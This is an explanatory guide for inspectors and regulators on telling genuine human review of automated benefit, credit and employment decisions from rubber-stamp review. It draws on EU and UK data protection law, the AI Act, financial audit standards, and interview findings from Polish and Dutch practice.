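# How inspectors can tell substantive AI oversight from paper oversight during an audit

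## What counts as substantive oversight, and which laws require it?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people monitor an AI system's outputs or actions and have the power to correct, reject or stop them. Lawmakers rely on it as a safeguard where organisations use AI to help decide who gets a loan, a benefit, a job interview or a medical test. EU law calls the organisation that uses the system the deployer and the one that built it the provider. A deployer normally complies by appointing reviewers, who check the system's output before or after it takes effect. A regulator or auditor later has to establish whether the reviewers make any difference.

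Suppose two city benefits offices license the same system, which reads applications and proposes refusals. Both require a trained caseworker to review and sign every proposed refusal, and both can show an inspector a complete set of signatures. In one office, the caseworker opens the file, calls the applicant if the income figures look odd, and approves some of the applications the system proposed refusing. In the other, each caseworker has a target of 600 cases a day and must justify to a manager in writing any decision to reject a proposal. Caseworkers there click "confirm" about every fifty seconds.

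The click-through office has paper oversight, which exists in policies, roles and signatures but does not influence outcomes. The other office may have substantive oversight, in which reviewers examine cases, can change outcomes and catch a useful share of the errors. Overturning some refusals isn't enough to show this, because the caseworker could be overturning the wrong ones.

### Four conditions for an effective reviewer

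In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They consider a reviewer effective if and only if four conditions hold.

The reviewer needs *causal power*, the ability to change the system or its effects. A reviewer lacks it if the stop button does not work or if the workplace ignores their objections by default. Sterz and colleagues call these "pseudo-options" and distinguish them from options that are real but unattractive, such as halting a whole production line. The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, describes a case from England's 2020 school exams. The exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had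 predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

*Epistemic access* means knowing enough about the situation to see that something is wrong and which action would put it right. *Self-control* means being able to choose a course of action and carry it through, which requires attention as well as freedom. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone monitoring a fleet of self-driving vehicles, in a job so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander. The last condition, *fitting intentions*, means that the reviewer wants to do the job properly. A racist who oversees a university admissions system could have power, knowledge and self-control, and use them to mark down applicants of colour.

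An overseer's intentions are hard to inspect, but inspectors can more easily examine the job that shapes them. Sterz and colleagues describe a personnel manager who must guard against unfair selection but also invite only the candidates who look most promising. These duties conflict when fairness means inviting someone the system ranked lower. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and research into job design, similarly argues that a good interface cannot stop a person from acting on conflicting interests, but that motivating work makes appropriate intentions more likely.

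On this account, effectiveness is a matter of degree, and "effective" means "effective enough in this setting". Sterz and colleagues don't specify how much is enough, which leaves an inspector to decide what share of errors reviewers must catch in loan refusals or cancer scans. Their account is also conceptual, and they accept that linking particular working conditions to the four requirements would take considerable empirical research. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues on a 2025 expert seminar, keeps the four requirements but adds that evaluation should measure results, such as whether reviewers detect and override wrong outputs. An inspector can sensibly use results to judge whether oversight works and, if it doesn't, use the four requirements to find out why.

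### Automation bias and the diligent reviewer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Sterz and colleagues point out that when a system is nearly always right, it is rational for people to turn their attention to other work, and that if nothing bad happens for a while, they learn to be careless. Experts are susceptible too. In an experiment published in *Radiology* in 2023 and cited by the EDPS, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, whatever their level of experience.

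Reviewers can be diligent but ineffective, which puts their oversight between paper oversight and effective oversight. In a hypothetical third benefits office, caseworkers spend fifteen minutes on each proposed refusal, read everything on the screen and have full authority to reject it. But the screen shows only a score and the system's own summary, and the payslips are in another database that caseworkers cannot open. When the system misreads a payslip, even a careful caseworker approves the refusal because they cannot see the error.

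The distinction matters because the remedies differ. In the click-through office, management caused the problem with its targets and its penalty for disagreement, and can fix it by cutting the caseload, dropping the written justification and making sure that rejections stand. Those changes would not help the third office, where staff already take their time but need the payslips. Elsewhere, diligent but ineffective review may improve if reviewers train on examples of the system's errors, or if they form a view of the case before they see the system's output. Sterz and colleagues list both remedies but report that the benefits of training have been inconsistent across studies. If nothing raises the detection rate, the share of wrong outputs that reviewers catch, the deployer should stop counting review as a safeguard and reduce the risk in some other way.

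A reviewer who feels accountable may pay closer attention, but Sterz and colleagues note that reviewers who must file a report after each override may let a wrong output stand when they doubt they could explain the change. An inspector who mistakes ineffective oversight for paper oversight and orders more documentation could therefore lead reviewers to correct fewer wrong outputs.

### Data protection law: was a person really involved?

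Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision, meaning one made without meaningful human involvement, if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and explicit consent. The GDPR does not require organisations to oversee AI, but a deployer whose reviewers approve decisions without considering them cannot claim to be outside Article 22 and must show that an exception applies.

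Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", as quoted in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, a note from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD). The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Routinely applying automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result does not count as oversight. In its *SCHUFA* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice has since held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a third party relies on it decisively.

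The AEPD breaks the assessment into factors that an inspector can look up or ask about: the reviewer's formal authority, training, independence from pressure, information, tools and time. In its example on time, a reviewer must check 100 reports of 100 pages each in a day. That is about 21 pages a minute over eight hours, which is too fast for a real review even if the reviewer signs every report.

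Section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the United Kingdom's version of the rule, with new provisions. Under the new Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone who applies this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling.

The statute does not define "meaningful", but draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, sets out criteria. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), on automated decision-making (ADM), expects a person to review the decision when the review can still affect the outcome, to have the discretion and authority to alter it, to understand the system's logic and limits, and to take account of the data behind it. This must happen for every decision, before it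 takes effect. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. The organisation should also record how the person took part. These criteria could still change, as the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) describes the guidance as under consultation and as groundwork for a statutory code.

A finding of paper oversight has milder consequences in Britain than in the EU, where the starting point is a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. The ICO says organisations in Britain may make such decisions subject to some restrictions, chiefly on sensitive data. They must then provide safeguards, including a way for people to contest the decision and obtain human intervention.

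Neither test measures the share of errors that reviewers catch, so an office whose reviewers read the full file, exercise their own judgement and still miss most errors would probably pass both. The third benefits office is a harder case, because its caseworkers have authority but never see the payslips, and both sets of guidance expect reviewers to consider the relevant data. The EDPS goes further. It treats a process as in effect automated if the operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, and it says deployers should presume automation by default where operators rely heavily on recommendations. On that view, Article 22 could apply to cases of severe automation bias. But the EDPS states that its briefing offers no legal interpretation, so an inspector should not base a finding on it alone.

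### The AI Act: could a person have intervened?

The EU's AI Act splits the duty of oversight between providers and deployers. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems that can "be effectively overseen by natural persons" while in use (quoted from the Future of Life Institute's *Article 14*). Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

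Article 14(4) requires the provider to enable a reviewer, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's capacities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Sterz and colleagues compared this list with their four conditions and found that it covers power and knowledge well, has little that directly corresponds to intentions, and omits any understanding of the system's *input*. The third benefits office lacks that understanding, so an inspector who checks Article 14(4) item by item could miss why the office's reviews fail.

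*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the item on automation bias. It argues that the Act puts this duty mainly on providers and does not deal adequately with design and working context as causes of the bias, and that a duty to enable "awareness" will be difficult to enforce. The objection seems right for audits, because a training slide about automation bias shows only that someone mentioned it.

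The AI Act and data protection law also place the human in different positions. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares the human's position to a gate if no decision can be made without a person's contribution, and to a switch if the system decides by default and a person can prevent or change its decisions. Lawyers commonly read Article 22 of the GDPR as requiring a gate, whereas Baum and Laux see Article 14 of the AI Act as requiring a switch and someone able and prepared to use it. A supervisor who watches a dashboard and can halt the system might therefore satisfy the AI Act while every decision on the dashboard remains solely automated under the GDPR.

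The click-through caseworkers also fit this scheme as a gate, because no refusal goes out without their click. Baum and Laux accept that a mandatory sign-off is a gate even when it has become routine. Lawful oversight typically requires a person in the right position, but that person must also have the information, capacity and authority to use the position effectively. An organisation chart or process diagram can show only that the person holds the position.

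Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, postponed them, giving as reasons the late preparation of technical standards and the slow creation of national supervisory structures. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the regulation, gives the new dates:

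- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, among them recruitment, credit scoring and border control;
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices.

These rules do not apply to a system that was on the market or in service before its compliance date unless its design changes significantly after that date. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless of design changes. Before asking about a system's reviewers, an inspector therefore needs to know when the system entered service and what has changed since.

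Standards will not soon settle what counts as substantive oversight. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, lists one published harmonised standard, on quality management, and the rest are still in development. Until the Act's oversight requirements take effect, data protection law is a stronger basis for a finding about oversight in the EU, and inspectors have to take most of their methods for testing reviewers from other fields.

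### What inspectors may demand

The AI Act's general rules on market surveillance have applied since 2 August 2026, so authorities have their powers before the oversight duties take effect. These rules build on Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's law on product inspections.

| Provision | What the authority may do | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 58(1) | Order information, carry out data protection audits, and obtain access to personal data, premises and processing equipment | Organisations that process personal data |
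| Regulation 2019/1020, Article 14(4) | Require documents and data, inspect sites unannounced, enter business premises, and acquire and reverse-engineer samples | All operators under the AI Act, including deployers |
| AI Act, Article 74(12) and (13) | Obtain documentation and the data sets used in development; obtain source code only if it is necessary and other checks have proved insufficient | Providers of high-risk systems |
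| AI Act, Article 75a | Enter premises, copy records, question staff and record their answers | Operators under the EU's AI Office |
| AI Act, Article 77 | Obtain documentation through the market surveillance authority, and ask it to organise technical testing | Providers and deployers, at the request of bodies that protect fundamental rights |

Regulation 2019/1020 explicitly allows unannounced visits. Under the GDPR, access to premises follows EU or national procedural law, so the rules on unannounced visits can vary by country. The current text in the European Commission's *Article 74* also lets authorities use their inspection and sampling powers remotely, which suits software that a deployer runs in the cloud.

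For oversight, the most important line in Article 74 extends the term "economic operator" in Regulation 2019/1020 to every operator under the AI Act, including deployers, where the reviewers work. The broad right to documentation and data sets in Article 74(12) applies only to providers. An inspector who wants a deployer's decision log, the time-stamped record of what the system proposed and what the reviewer did, should therefore rely on Regulation 2019/1020 or, if the log contains personal data, on a data protection authority's powers under the GDPR.

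Which body carries out the inspection depends on the AI system and where it is used. Financial supervisors normally handle AI that banks and insurers use in their regulated services. Member states must designate data protection authorities or similarly independent bodies for AI used in law enforcement, border control and justice. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has exclusive competence over most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and over AI in very large online platforms and search engines. It covers deployers only if they are also the provider or belong to the provider's company group.

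None of these provisions mentions testing the reviewers themselves. *Article 77, EU AI Act* allows testing of the high-risk system "through technical means", but only on a reasoned request from a fundamental rights body. An authority would probably have to rely on its general audit and investigation powers, or get the deployer's agreement, to place a deliberately wrong output in a caseworker's queue and see whether anyone catches it.

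## Why is a signed review weak evidence?

To show an inspector that its oversight works, a deployer will probably start with its signed reviews. A signature shows that someone reached the end of the procedure, but not whether they opened the file or would have noticed a mistake in it. Financial auditors know this problem well, because companies rely on managers to review figures before publication, and auditors must judge whether those reviews would catch an error.

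### Design and operating effectiveness

Auditors of US public companies follow the standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Its *AS 2201* (2007) covers audits of internal controls, the checks a company uses to prevent or detect errors and fraud in its accounts. Auditors must test whether a control is designed effectively and whether it operates effectively. The design is effective if the control would prevent or detect significant errors when people with the necessary authority and competence carry it out as prescribed. The control operates effectively if people with that authority and competence do carry it out as designed.

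The click-through benefits office may have a sound written procedure, which requires caseworkers to read every file and reject bad proposals, but staff do not follow it. In the office where caseworkers cannot open the payslips, staff follow the procedure, but it cannot catch a misread payslip. An inspector who only read the manual could pass the first office, and one who only checked that staff follow the manual could pass the second. The two faults sometimes overlap. If the target of 600 cases a day is part of the official procedure, the click-through office's procedure is also badly designed.

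According to the PCAOB, a walkthrough is ordinarily enough to evaluate a control's design. The auditor follows one transaction from its origin to the final record, using the same documents and software as the staff, and questions the staff at each important step. An inspector of AI oversight could similarly follow one proposed refusal through the caseworker's screens, and would probably find the missing payslips in the first case.

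### How auditors rank the evidence

The PCAOB ranks four kinds of test by the evidence they ordinarily produce, from least to most. For AI oversight they would look roughly like this:

1. Inquiry: the inspector asks reviewers and managers how they handle cases.
2. Observation: the inspector watches them do it.
3. Inspection of documents: the inspector reads case notes, decision logs and other records of the review.
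4. Re-performance: the inspector, or an independent expert, decides a sample of past cases again and compares the results.

Under the PCAOB's rules, inquiry alone never provides enough evidence to conclude that a control is effective. The people who answer have an interest in the result, and even honest caseworkers may describe the procedure in the manual instead of what they do when busy. The US Federal Trade Commission put a similar limit on Facebook's privacy assessors in its 2019 settlement with the company. The PCAOB does let auditors rely on inquiry alone to check whether a control has changed since they tested it earlier in the year, if the risk is low.

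The PCAOB also notes that the right test depends on whether a control leaves documentary evidence of how it operated. A click on "confirm" leaves almost none, even though the ranking might seem to place a signature above observation because it is a document. In the click-through office, an inspector would probably learn more by watching a caseworker for an hour than by reading a year of confirmations.

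Auditors generally need less evidence to conclude that a control is failing than to conclude that it works. Approving long files in fifty seconds could do much to support a finding of paper oversight, but spending fifteen minutes on each doesn't establish that the oversight is substantive. A single missed error doesn't show that a control is failing, because an effective control doesn't have to work every time.

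An absence of known errors is also weak evidence of substantive oversight. Auditors have to test a control directly and cannot infer that it works from finding no mistakes in the accounts. The same applies when a deployer points to a year without complaints. The AI system may have made few errors that year, leaving reviewers little to catch, or people harmed by its errors may not have known they could complain.

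### When the control is a manager's review

Auditors call this kind of control a management review control. *Perspectives on Management Review Controls* (Fogarty, Beasley and Prawitt, 2020) defines it as a review of aggregated financial information or estimates by knowledgeable staff, who look for misstatements. For example, a finance director might compare a quarter's spending with the budget and look into any large difference. Like an AI system's reviewer, the director judges work they did not produce and may be under pressure to approve it. The paper gives the example of earnings targets, which can lead a manager to discount bad news.

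Verifying that someone signed off a review "provides little or no evidence by itself about the control's effectiveness", according to the Center for Audit Quality's *Select Auditing Considerations for the 2013 Audit Cycle* (2013). The Center, which is affiliated with the US accountants' institute, was summarising Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11 for audit firms. The PCAOB's staff issued that alert in October 2013 to address weaknesses that its inspectors often found in audits of internal control.

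Instead of relying on a signature, auditors should look for evidence of what the reviewer did to identify and investigate significant differences, and what the reviewer concluded. They also examine the review's objective and frequency, the information it uses, the reviewer's competence and authority, and the criteria for investigating a difference. The level of detail matters because a manager who compares only company-wide totals can miss an overstatement in one branch that cancels out an understatement in another. If the manager relies on a computer-generated report, auditors must also test the controls over the report's accuracy and completeness.

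Most of this also applies to AI oversight. An inspector can ask what should make a caseworker doubt a proposed refusal, then look for cases where a caseworker had such a doubt and check what they did. The requirement to test the report is especially useful where reviewers see only the system's own summary, as in the office without the payslips.

The alert has limited legal force. PCAOB's *Staff Guidance* page still listed it in December 2025, but describes such documents as staff views, not rules or policies of the Board. The ranking of tests has a firmer basis because it is part of AS 2201 itself, and the amendments that take effect on 15 December 2026 leave it unchanged.

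Audit firms test other companies' controls, but they have had the same trouble with their own reviews. Before a firm issues an audit report, another reviewer must evaluate the audit team's main judgments. According to the CAQ, the PCAOB reported in December 2013 that firms' methods for this review were generally consistent with its standard but did not always lead to a properly executed review. In a number of deficient audits, reviewers missed deficiencies they should have identified.

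Auditors can also demand too much evidence. Fogarty and colleagues conducted 24 interviews with accounting staff at eight public companies and eight interviews with their auditors. Company staff complained that auditors wanted every detail of a reviewer's data, reasoning and discussions in writing, and that each new document prompted questions that required more documents. They saw little or no improvement in the controls. This complaint comes from the people who had to produce the documents, organisations linked to auditors and finance executives supported the study, and the interviewers did not speak to regulators. It still matters for AI oversight, because a caseworker may handle dozens of cases a day, and writing a memo on each would take time away from the files. Inspectors would do better to look first for traces that a real review leaves anyway, such as opened attachments, calls to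 applicants and corrected figures.

### Checklists or experiments?

Researchers on AI oversight disagree about how far an inspector should go beyond documents. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes options ranging from checklists to empirical testing.

A checklist turns the law into items an auditor can tick, such as whether the reviewer has been told about automation bias, has had training and has a stop button. Checklists are familiar and easy to carry out, but an organisation can satisfy every item without its reviewers catching any errors. There is also no obvious point at which to stop adding items, since the list could specify the reviewer's skills, the maximum length of a shift and much else. It is also unclear how often an auditor should repeat the check.

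In an empirical test, reviewers oversee the system for a set period while researchers record whether they detect wrong outputs, intervene when necessary and override the outputs they should. Researchers can also compare designs, for example by giving groups of reviewers different explanations of the system's output. Such a test measures effectiveness directly, but it requires people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction, and the results may not transfer from one workplace to another. A new version of the system or a change of staff may call for another test. Some questions would need several studies to answer reliably.

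Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with empirical tests, for instance by running a test when a checklist does not give a sufficiently clear result. That trigger seems too weak, because the click-through office would have every box ticked and so would not be tested, even though it needs testing most. The PCAOB's approach is better here because it requires auditors to obtain more evidence for riskier controls, however tidy the paperwork looks.

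Neither method solves the problem of missing criteria. People disagree about what counts as a fair decision, so it can be impossible to say whether a reviewer was right to let one stand. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a deployer can later justify whatever it did as the "best possible" option. An inspector can make this harder by asking for documents, dated before the system went live, that state which errors reviewers were supposed to catch and how many. If the deployer has to write these criteria during the audit, its reviewers were working without any.

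Technical guides to the AI Act can steer auditors towards checklists. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) matches the Act's requirements with ways to verify them. It classes each method as a "control", which checks processes and safeguards, or a "test", which is an empirical evaluation. For robustness it lists several tests, including stress tests and simulated attacks. All seven of its methods for human oversight are controls, such as confirming that an operator can take over and that the system keeps tamper-evident logs. The paper treats controls and tests as complementary and does not present its list as exhaustive, but an auditor who used only those seven methods would not measure how many errors reviewers catch.

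### The EDPS checklist

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published in May 2026, is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions. Many of its items concern documents, such as a governance framework and a list of the skills each role needs. The items below instead concern what reviewers do or the conditions they work in.

| What the institution should do | What an inspector could learn from it |
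|---|---|
| Define measures such as the error detection rate and override frequency, and report them to management | Whether reviewers catch errors, and whether managers would notice if they stopped |
| Periodically test operators' decisions without the system's help | Whether they can still judge a case for themselves |
| Have more than one person independently check high-stakes decisions, and record how often they agree | Whether the additional check ever changes anything |
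| Set a maximum workload per shift, and give operators no other tasks during oversight | Whether a real review is possible in the time available |
| Measure operators' average reaction time | Whether they could step in before a decision takes effect |
| Let operators halt the whole system without fear of reprisal | Whether their authority exists in practice |
| Record and analyse every override, and audit a sample of the logs, for example 10%, that covers different outcomes | Whether errors slip through in approvals as well as refusals |
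| Regularly plant errors, and measure how accurately and quickly operators respond | What share of known errors reviewers catch |

The EDPS says institutions should use planted errors only when they can do so without harming operators' performance or affecting individuals. It also warns that a system that needs frequent human intervention to work correctly should not be in production until its faults are fixed. A high override rate can therefore be a sign that reviewers are doing their job but the system is faulty.

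An institution could still tick this checklist's box for defining a detection rate without ever calculating one, and the EDPS sets no minimum rate. An inspector should ask for the figures, the method behind them, who produced them and what managers did when the rate fell. Under AS 2201, auditors may use the work of a company's own staff only as far as those staff are competent and objective, and should not use the work of anyone with low objectivity. By that standard, a self-assessment by the team whose reviews are in question would be hard to accept.

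The EDPS says that the checklist "is not designed to be used as a formal compliance assessment tool" and that it does not determine where the law requires oversight. An inspector can use its questions but cannot cite an unticked box as a breach.

### Where the technical standards stand

A harmonised standard could give inspectors firmer criteria, because a provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the matching parts of the AI Act. In February 2026, the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) described a single draft, prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight. The European standards committee has since split up that draft and given oversight its own, prEN 18229-3. The German edition of prEN 18229-3, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), appeared on 7 August 2026 and was open for public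 comment until 7 October.

DIN's published contents list includes clauses on awareness of automation bias, "Testing for automation bias", retrospective review and overload. Requiring tests would be a clear advance on a training slide. But when the project was registered in March, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), an entry from Serbia's standards institute (ISS), listed the main audience as organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. A provider that tests for automation bias on its own volunteers will learn little about how it affects caseworkers with 600 cases a day.

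The draft could also change. Before the quality management standard was published, it drew 1,288 comments and failed to win enough votes in a consultation that closed in January 2026.

ISO/IEC 42105, the international standard on human oversight, was still under development in July 2026, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. The draft, ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), which national bodies voted on until February 2026, applies to organisations of all types, including deployers. It offers guidance, so inspectors can use it as a benchmark but cannot enforce it. Interim recommendations from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), refer readers to prEN 18229-1 for human oversight, but since the standard was split, that part covers only logging, and inspectors need Part 3 instead.

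## What can interviews reveal?

Interviews are weak evidence that oversight works, but they can explain what other evidence shows. If a decision log shows that reviewers almost never reject the system's proposals, the proposals may be good, the reviewers may be rushing, or someone may have told them not to interfere. These explanations call for different findings, and an inspector often can't tell which is true without asking.

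### What interviews found in Polish employment offices

Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment offices used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three "profiles", which determined what help they could apply for. About a third of them went into profile III, which excluded them from most programmes. A counsellor interviewed each person and entered the answers to 16 of the algorithm's 24 questions. The software took the other eight answers from existing records and proposed a profile, which the counsellor could change.

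Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, drew on interviews with counsellors, managers and unemployed people, as well as ministry documents and statistics. Ministry figures from 2015 show that 49.3% of counsellors had changed a proposed profile at least once, but they changed only 0.58% of all profiles. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, put the share of profiles changed below 4%, perhaps because their figure covers more years.

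In *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (2022), which also combined interviews, documents and statistics, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that staff were reluctant to overrule the algorithm even though they were critical of it, so trust does not explain their reluctance. Counsellors had to type a justification only if they changed the profile the algorithm proposed. Writing it took time, and the ministry could check it. A green on-screen warning also reminded them that the system recorded every change.

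The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) quotes a blunter warning that one counsellor recalled in *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). A trainer who had helped design the tool told staff not to correct profiles "because the Ministry will check it" and they would "have to explain themselves". This is one person's recollection, but it fits the warning on the screen. A log could not have captured it, because logs record only the changes counsellors make, not those they decide against.

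The interviews also showed that counsellors influenced results in ways a log would not record. The questionnaire listed 22 reasons why someone might struggle to find work, but homelessness was not one of them. Some counsellors ticked the nearest option, such as "too much competition", and others looked for a related problem that was on the list. A third approach was to make sure that a homeless person ended up in profile III whatever the score. Because staff could shape a result without openly correcting it, the share of changed profiles understates their influence. That influence did not necessarily protect anyone, since profile III offered the least help and nobody could appeal against their profile.

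The Polish algorithm used fixed rules, not machine learning. Its counsellors also met each person and typed in most of the data, so they had more chances to influence the result than caseworkers whose system reads applications directly. The deterrents should transfer better to other systems, because they came from managers, trainers and the ministry. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) argues that earlier research focused on the mental limitations that make staff rely too much on automation, and neglected their working context. An inspector who thinks only about automation bias could likewise fail to ask what trainers told staff.

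### Choosing whom to interview

A manager asked to supply interviewees will probably offer the most experienced and articulate reviewers. The inspector should choose from the decision log instead, because it shows who handled the cases. In the click-through benefits office, a useful selection might include the fastest caseworker, the one who rejects the most proposals, one who used to reject proposals but stopped, and a few picked at random. The caseworker who stopped may be the most informative, because something probably changed their behaviour. Former staff are also worth tracing because they no longer depend on the employer.

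The inspector should interview reviewers one at a time, without managers present, and in quick succession, so that they have little chance to discuss the questions with each other. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that staff in a strongly hierarchical organisation may not feel free to go against an algorithm. Such staff are also unlikely to feel free to admit this in front of their manager.

Inspectors need to interview managers separately, because managers know about incentives that reviewers may not mention. One Polish manager told the researchers that staff had to "pick raisins", meaning give scarce places on programmes to the people most likely to find work. This improved the office's results and earned its staff bonuses. Similar incentives might lead reviewers to favour some outcomes over others.

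People affected by the decisions can confirm or contradict a reviewer's account. The Polish researchers interviewed an unemployed person who had not known beforehand about the profiling and could not say which profile the counsellor had assigned. If caseworkers say they call applicants about odd income figures, the inspector can ask a few applicants whether anyone called.

### Asking about real cases

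Reviewers can answer general questions by repeating the manual. Inspectors do better to open three or four of the reviewer's own cases from the past fortnight, without announcing which ones, and ask what the reviewer looked at, whether anything made them hesitate, and what would have changed their mind. A good mix includes a fast approval, a rejection and a case that later led to a complaint. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens similarly advises going through the process with a reviewer to see what appears on their screen.

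A reviewer who handles 600 cases a day will not remember most of them, so forgetting a case doesn't prove that they never examined it. When a reviewer doesn't remember a case, the inspector can ask them to work through the file again and explain what they would normally check.

The wording of the questions also matters. About half of the Polish counsellors could truthfully have said that they had changed a profile, although staff changed fewer than six in every thousand of them. Asking "Have you ever overruled the system?" would therefore have made oversight look much stronger than it was. If the inspector instead asks "When did you last overrule it, and in which case?", the answer can be checked.

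The inspector should compare the answers with each other and with the records, but a conflict with the log doesn't prove that an answer is false. A caseworker may have read the file in another program before the log started timing. The inspector should ask the reviewer about the discrepancy before drawing a conclusion.

### Questions from the Dutch guidance

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens wrote its guidance for organisations that set up human intervention and for the staff who carry it out, but inspectors can also use many of its questions. The consultation version of March 2025 groups the questions under people, technology and design, process, and governance, and states that they are not a checklist because some will not suit a given process. The final version of July 2025 keeps those four themes, according to the authority's announcement, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025).

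Between the two versions, the authority's *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025) summarised the responses it had received. Respondents suggested giving reviewers a way to record disagreement with the algorithm, writing down what a reviewer in doubt should do, and training managers as well as reviewers. An inspector can ask about all three. Several respondents also wanted the authority to clarify the document's legal status, so an inspector should use the answers as evidence of whether a decision is solely automated, rather than treat a poor answer as a breach in itself.

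The table adapts questions from the consultation version of the guidance. An inspector who quotes the guidance in a finding should use the wording of the final version. The answers are invented examples of what caseworkers who review proposed benefit refusals might say.

| Question | Substantive answer | Paper answer | Record that could confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long did you spend on this case, and how long do you usually spend? | "About 25 minutes, because the income figures didn't add up. Most take ten." | "As long as each case needs." | Times at which the caseworker opened the file and decided |
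| How many cases must you finish in a day, and what happens if you fall short? | "We aim for 40. I did 31 on Tuesday, and my manager gave the rest to someone else." | "Quality always comes first." | Team targets, appraisals and bonus rules |
| What did you look at besides the system's proposal? | "The payslips. One month was missing, so I called her." | "The system brings everything together for us." | Access records for other databases, call records and case notes |
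| Can you show me how to reject this proposal? | The caseworker does it on a test case without help. | "I'd raise it with my supervisor." | User permissions and past rejections |
| What happened after you last rejected one? | "We paid the claim, and the technical team asked me what the system had got wrong." | "We're fully empowered to challenge it." | The final decision, emails to the caseworker and appraisals |

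An interview answer that suggests paper oversight is a reason to ask a follow-up question, not a finding in itself. Some conscientious people recite the manual when they are nervous, and a caseworker who says they would go to a supervisor may be describing a procedure that works.

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens sets no minimum review time, because the time a reviewer needs depends on the decision and its consequences. It suggests going through the process several times with reviewers to estimate how long they typically take, using synthetic data if necessary. The inspector can also multiply the stated time per case by the number of cases. In one understaffed Polish office, counsellors spent about seven minutes on each interview and saw 60 to 70 people a day, which would take between seven and just over eight hours without a break. In national statistics for December 2014, the average interview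 was only 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds a question. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska took this as a sign that counsellors were not asking some of the questions directly.

The question about other information tests whether a reviewer can notice relevant facts that the system does not have. The Dutch authority gives the example of an algorithm that flags a warehouse worker for clocking in late, when a person might quickly see that the worker had been to the dentist. If reviewers have no room to consider such facts, the authority says, the decision could still count as solely automated. Inspectors can then ask when the reviewer last relied on a fact from outside the system.

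Asking reviewers to demonstrate a rejection reveals obstacles that may not be apparent from a policy. In another of the authority's examples, monitoring software tells a manager that an employee is underperforming. The manager sees at once that the alert concerns the wrong person, but has never learned how to change anything in the system. That manager might honestly say they are allowed to correct the alert.

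When asking about consequences for reviewers, an inspector should find out whether the organisation checks approvals of the algorithm's output as closely as rejections. The authority says reviewers should not be punished for mistakes they make when overriding the algorithm, but it also expects organisations to check the quality of reviewers' work. Those checks need not discourage overrides if they cover both kinds of decision, unlike the Polish rule, which required counsellors to justify a decision only when they changed the algorithm's result.

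### Coaching, fear and overconfidence

A deployer can coach its reviewers before an inspection, as factory managers have coached workers before labour audits. Identical phrases from several reviewers are a warning sign, although the reviewers may simply have attended the same course. Coaching works best against predictable questions. A caseworker can learn to say that they always check the payslips, but if they never opened a particular file, they will struggle to explain why a month of payslips is missing from it.

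Reviewers' fear is harder to overcome, because admitting that they approved files unread may mean confessing to misconduct, even if their targets left no alternative. If an inspector asks "What do you have to skip on a busy day?", they can describe the problem without accusing themselves or their manager. Respondents to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens consultation gave a related warning against shifting responsibility to individual reviewers for errors that often result from wider choices.

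The inspector should explain how they will use the answers, and should not promise anonymity if the details of a case would identify the speaker. A reviewer's account of pressure from management deserves more weight than praise for the process, because the reviewer has usually taken a risk by giving it. But a reviewer with a grievance may exaggerate, so the inspector should look for a target sheet or email that would support the complaint.

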